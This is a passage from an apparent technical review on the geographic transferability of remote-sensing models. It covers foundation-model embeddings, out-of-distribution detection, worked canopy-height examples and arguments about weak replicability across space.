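The lower limit keeps different inputs from having the same features, and the upper limit keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. However, both limits are based on the distance between raw inputs, which the features were meant to improve on. Thin haze may change an image's pixel values more than a different tree species does, and the network has to preserve both differences.

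### Foundation models and embeddings

Geospatial foundation models provide ready-made features that don't depend on the labels for one task. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) applies Meyer and Pebesma's method to a model of old-growth forest, to find where in the Carpathians the model could be used beyond its original study area.

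Embeddings can also put very different places close together. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) explains that most dimensions of an embedding mix several concepts. If one dimension responds to both deciduous forest in the training region and irrigated cropland elsewhere, the cropland can lie close to the forest training pixels and pass a distance check.

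Benson and colleagues tried to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. For Google's AlphaEarth, it turned 64 numbers into 1,024 features, about 16 of which were nonzero at a typical pixel. They compared the original dimensions and the new features with 20 groups of concepts from existing maps, such as water and cropland. The median original dimension matched 12 groups, while 88% of the new features matched at most one. However, most of the new features matched none, and it is unclear what those represent. Benson and colleagues also computed the area of applicability from the new features and concluded that it was not yet reliable enough for practical use.

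Distance from the training data can be combined with other warning signs. *SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong. It compares a scene's elevation, land cover and similar properties with those of the places in the foundation model's training data. It also groups the training embeddings into 64 clusters and measures how far a new image's embedding is from the nearest cluster centre. Another signal is the uncertainty of an ensemble trained for the task. A small decision tree combines these signals to accept or reject each image.

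Without any rejections, accuracy was below an acceptable level on 33% of test images for burn scars, 21% for floods and 53% for landslides. Rejecting images lowered the failure rate among the rest, and the combined signals did this better than single ones such as the ensemble's entropy. But the tree learns from failures on labelled images, so it may miss kinds of failure that those images don't contain. The distances are also measured from the foundation model's training data, which has no flood labels, so a river basin can be close to that data even if nobody has labelled a flood there.

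Inputs can differ from the training data because of software as well as location. Sialelli and colleagues warn that data providers may process the same satellite images differently. Training on one provider's images and predicting from another's can then change the inputs even within the same region. A distance check could catch this before anyone publishes a map.

Better detection of unfamiliar images does not necessarily show where predictions are wrong. In *RS-OOD*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used a model trained on satellite images and text to detect unfamiliar scenes from a few labelled examples, and report better results than existing methods. But in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) compared detection with classification accuracy on simulated and real radar images and found that detection could not substitute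 for measuring accuracy.

### New inputs and changed relationships

One reason for this gap is that a model can fail on familiar inputs. In a new region, some inputs may have values outside the training range, such as higher elevations, and their distance from the training data can reveal this. But distance cannot reveal when familiar input values go with different heights in the new region.

Suppose two forests produce the same range of satellite signals z, from 0 to 1. In forest A, on deep soil, the average height in metres is 10 + 20z. In forest B, on thin soil in a windy place, it is 5 + 12z. Individual heights vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 3 m. At z = 0.8, the average is 26 m in A and 14.6 m in B. A network trained in A predicts 26 m in both forests, with a 90% interval of 21.1 to 30.9 m. This interval covers 90% of the heights in A but less than 2% of those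 in B. If the training data include a pixel with z = 0.8, the dissimilarity index for such a pixel in B is zero, and the members of an ensemble trained in A would agree on 26 m.

A better measure of distance would not help. If B instead followed the same relationship as A, the labels from A and the images from B would be unchanged, so any method that uses only these data would give the same interval in both cases. For 90% coverage in either case, the interval at z = 0.8 would have to run from about 10.8 to 29.8 m, almost twice the original width. To choose those limits, a mapmaker would need to know how short the trees in B might be.

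Adding an input can make a changed relationship show up as an unfamiliar input value. If the network also received soil depth, B would be far from the training data and a distance check would flag it. But this requires knowing that soil depth matters and having a map of it. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that the area of applicability doesn't account for influences the model leaves out.

Coordinates are a readily available substitute for the missing variables. He and Jiang argue that methods should consider how dense the samples are in geographic space as well as among the other inputs. Such a method would flag forest B if it is far from A, but it would also flag every other distant forest, including those where the old relationship still holds.

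### Why replication across space may be weak

Goodchild and Li (2021), in *Replication across space and time must be weak*, give general reasons to expect relationships to change between regions. They define replicability as the ability to obtain similar results, within acceptable bounds of uncertainty, from similar data and methods. Their argument has three main premises:

1. The Earth's surface is spatially heterogeneous, so results depend on the study area.
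2. Models in the social and environmental sciences are incomplete. The missing variables almost certainly vary over space, so a model's coefficients and its fit will vary too.
3. There is no agreed standard for how close two results must be to count as a replication. Significance tests do not settle the matter, partly because spatial dependence violates their assumptions. For neural networks, there isn't even an obvious way to compare results, because the weights of two networks do not correspond to each other.

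They conclude that researchers should expect only weak replicability, in which some parts of a model hold everywhere and others vary. For example, a swimming pool may always affect the price of a house, but by a different amount in Arizona than in Minnesota. They expect replicability to decline with distance, although similar cities may be an exception even when far apart.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and together they make it likely that relationships differ between regions. They do not establish how large the differences are, and a difference of 0.2 m between two forests would hardly matter on a map with typical errors of 3 m. The third premise is less convincing for prediction than for explanation, because two networks with different weights can predict the same heights. Anyone with labels from the new region can compare the networks' errors and coverage, but someone still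 has to decide how large a loss of coverage is acceptable.

Goodchild and Li's argument implies that prediction intervals for an unsampled region should allow for differences between regions, although they do not discuss such intervals. Suppose the errors in a network's height predictions have a standard deviation of 3 m within each region, and the average error varies between regions with a standard deviation of 4 m. For a new region, the total standard deviation is √(9 + 16) = 5 m, and the 90% interval is ±8.2 m. An interval of ±4.9 m, based only on errors within a region, would cover about 68% of heights on average over many new regions, and far fewer in the worst of them.

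Estimating the variation between regions requires labels from several regions, and adding more labels from the same regions helps little. With five held-out regions and Gaussian errors, an estimate of 4 m would have a 90% confidence interval of about 2.6 to 9.5 m, even if each region had a million labels. The calculation also assumes that the new region is like a random draw from the same population as the other five, which is a poor assumption if those five are all in Europe and the new region is in the Amazon.

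### When geographic knowledge can justify transfer

Geographers can reply that they often know which regions are alike. Places with the same climate tend to have similar vegetation, so a model might work thousands of kilometres away in the same climate zone. Goodchild and Li's exception for similar cities follows the same reasoning. Physical laws are stronger grounds for transfer. Light travels at practically the same speed over Brazil as over Bavaria, so the same delay between two laser echoes means the same difference in height.

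But a climate zone can contain both young plantations and old natural forest, and a physical law usually covers only part of the process that leads from a measurement to a map. For example, no law gives the height of a tree from its colour. Lang and co-workers' laser-based canopy height estimates transferred to held-out regions better than the image-based predecessor of CHMv2 did to parts of New Zealand and Switzerland. This is consistent with the limits of physical laws, but only suggestive, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

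Researchers can test whether climate zones justify a particular transfer by holding out whole regions and comparing the errors. If the zones are informative, average errors should vary much less between regions in the same zone than between regions in different zones, and prediction intervals should keep their coverage when the model is transferred within a zone. Tests on whole regions are uncommon. Of the 137 hazard studies that Farajpoor and Narimani examined, only 25 held out a region in their main evaluation. They also argue that an area-of-applicability analysis complements an independent test but does not replace it. Justifying a transfer with a physical law would require evidence that the inputs include every quantity in the law and that its constants do not depend on local conditions the model leaves out.

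The most direct evidence is a small sample from the new region. In forest B, the network's predictions at z = 0.8 are on average 11.4 m too high. With 20 independent sites at that signal, the average error would have a standard error of 3/√20 = 0.67 m, so this bias would be obvious, and even a 2 m bias would be about three standard errors from zero. The sites need to be spread across the region so that their errors are close to independent. A good result would support using the network only in the kinds of forest sampled.
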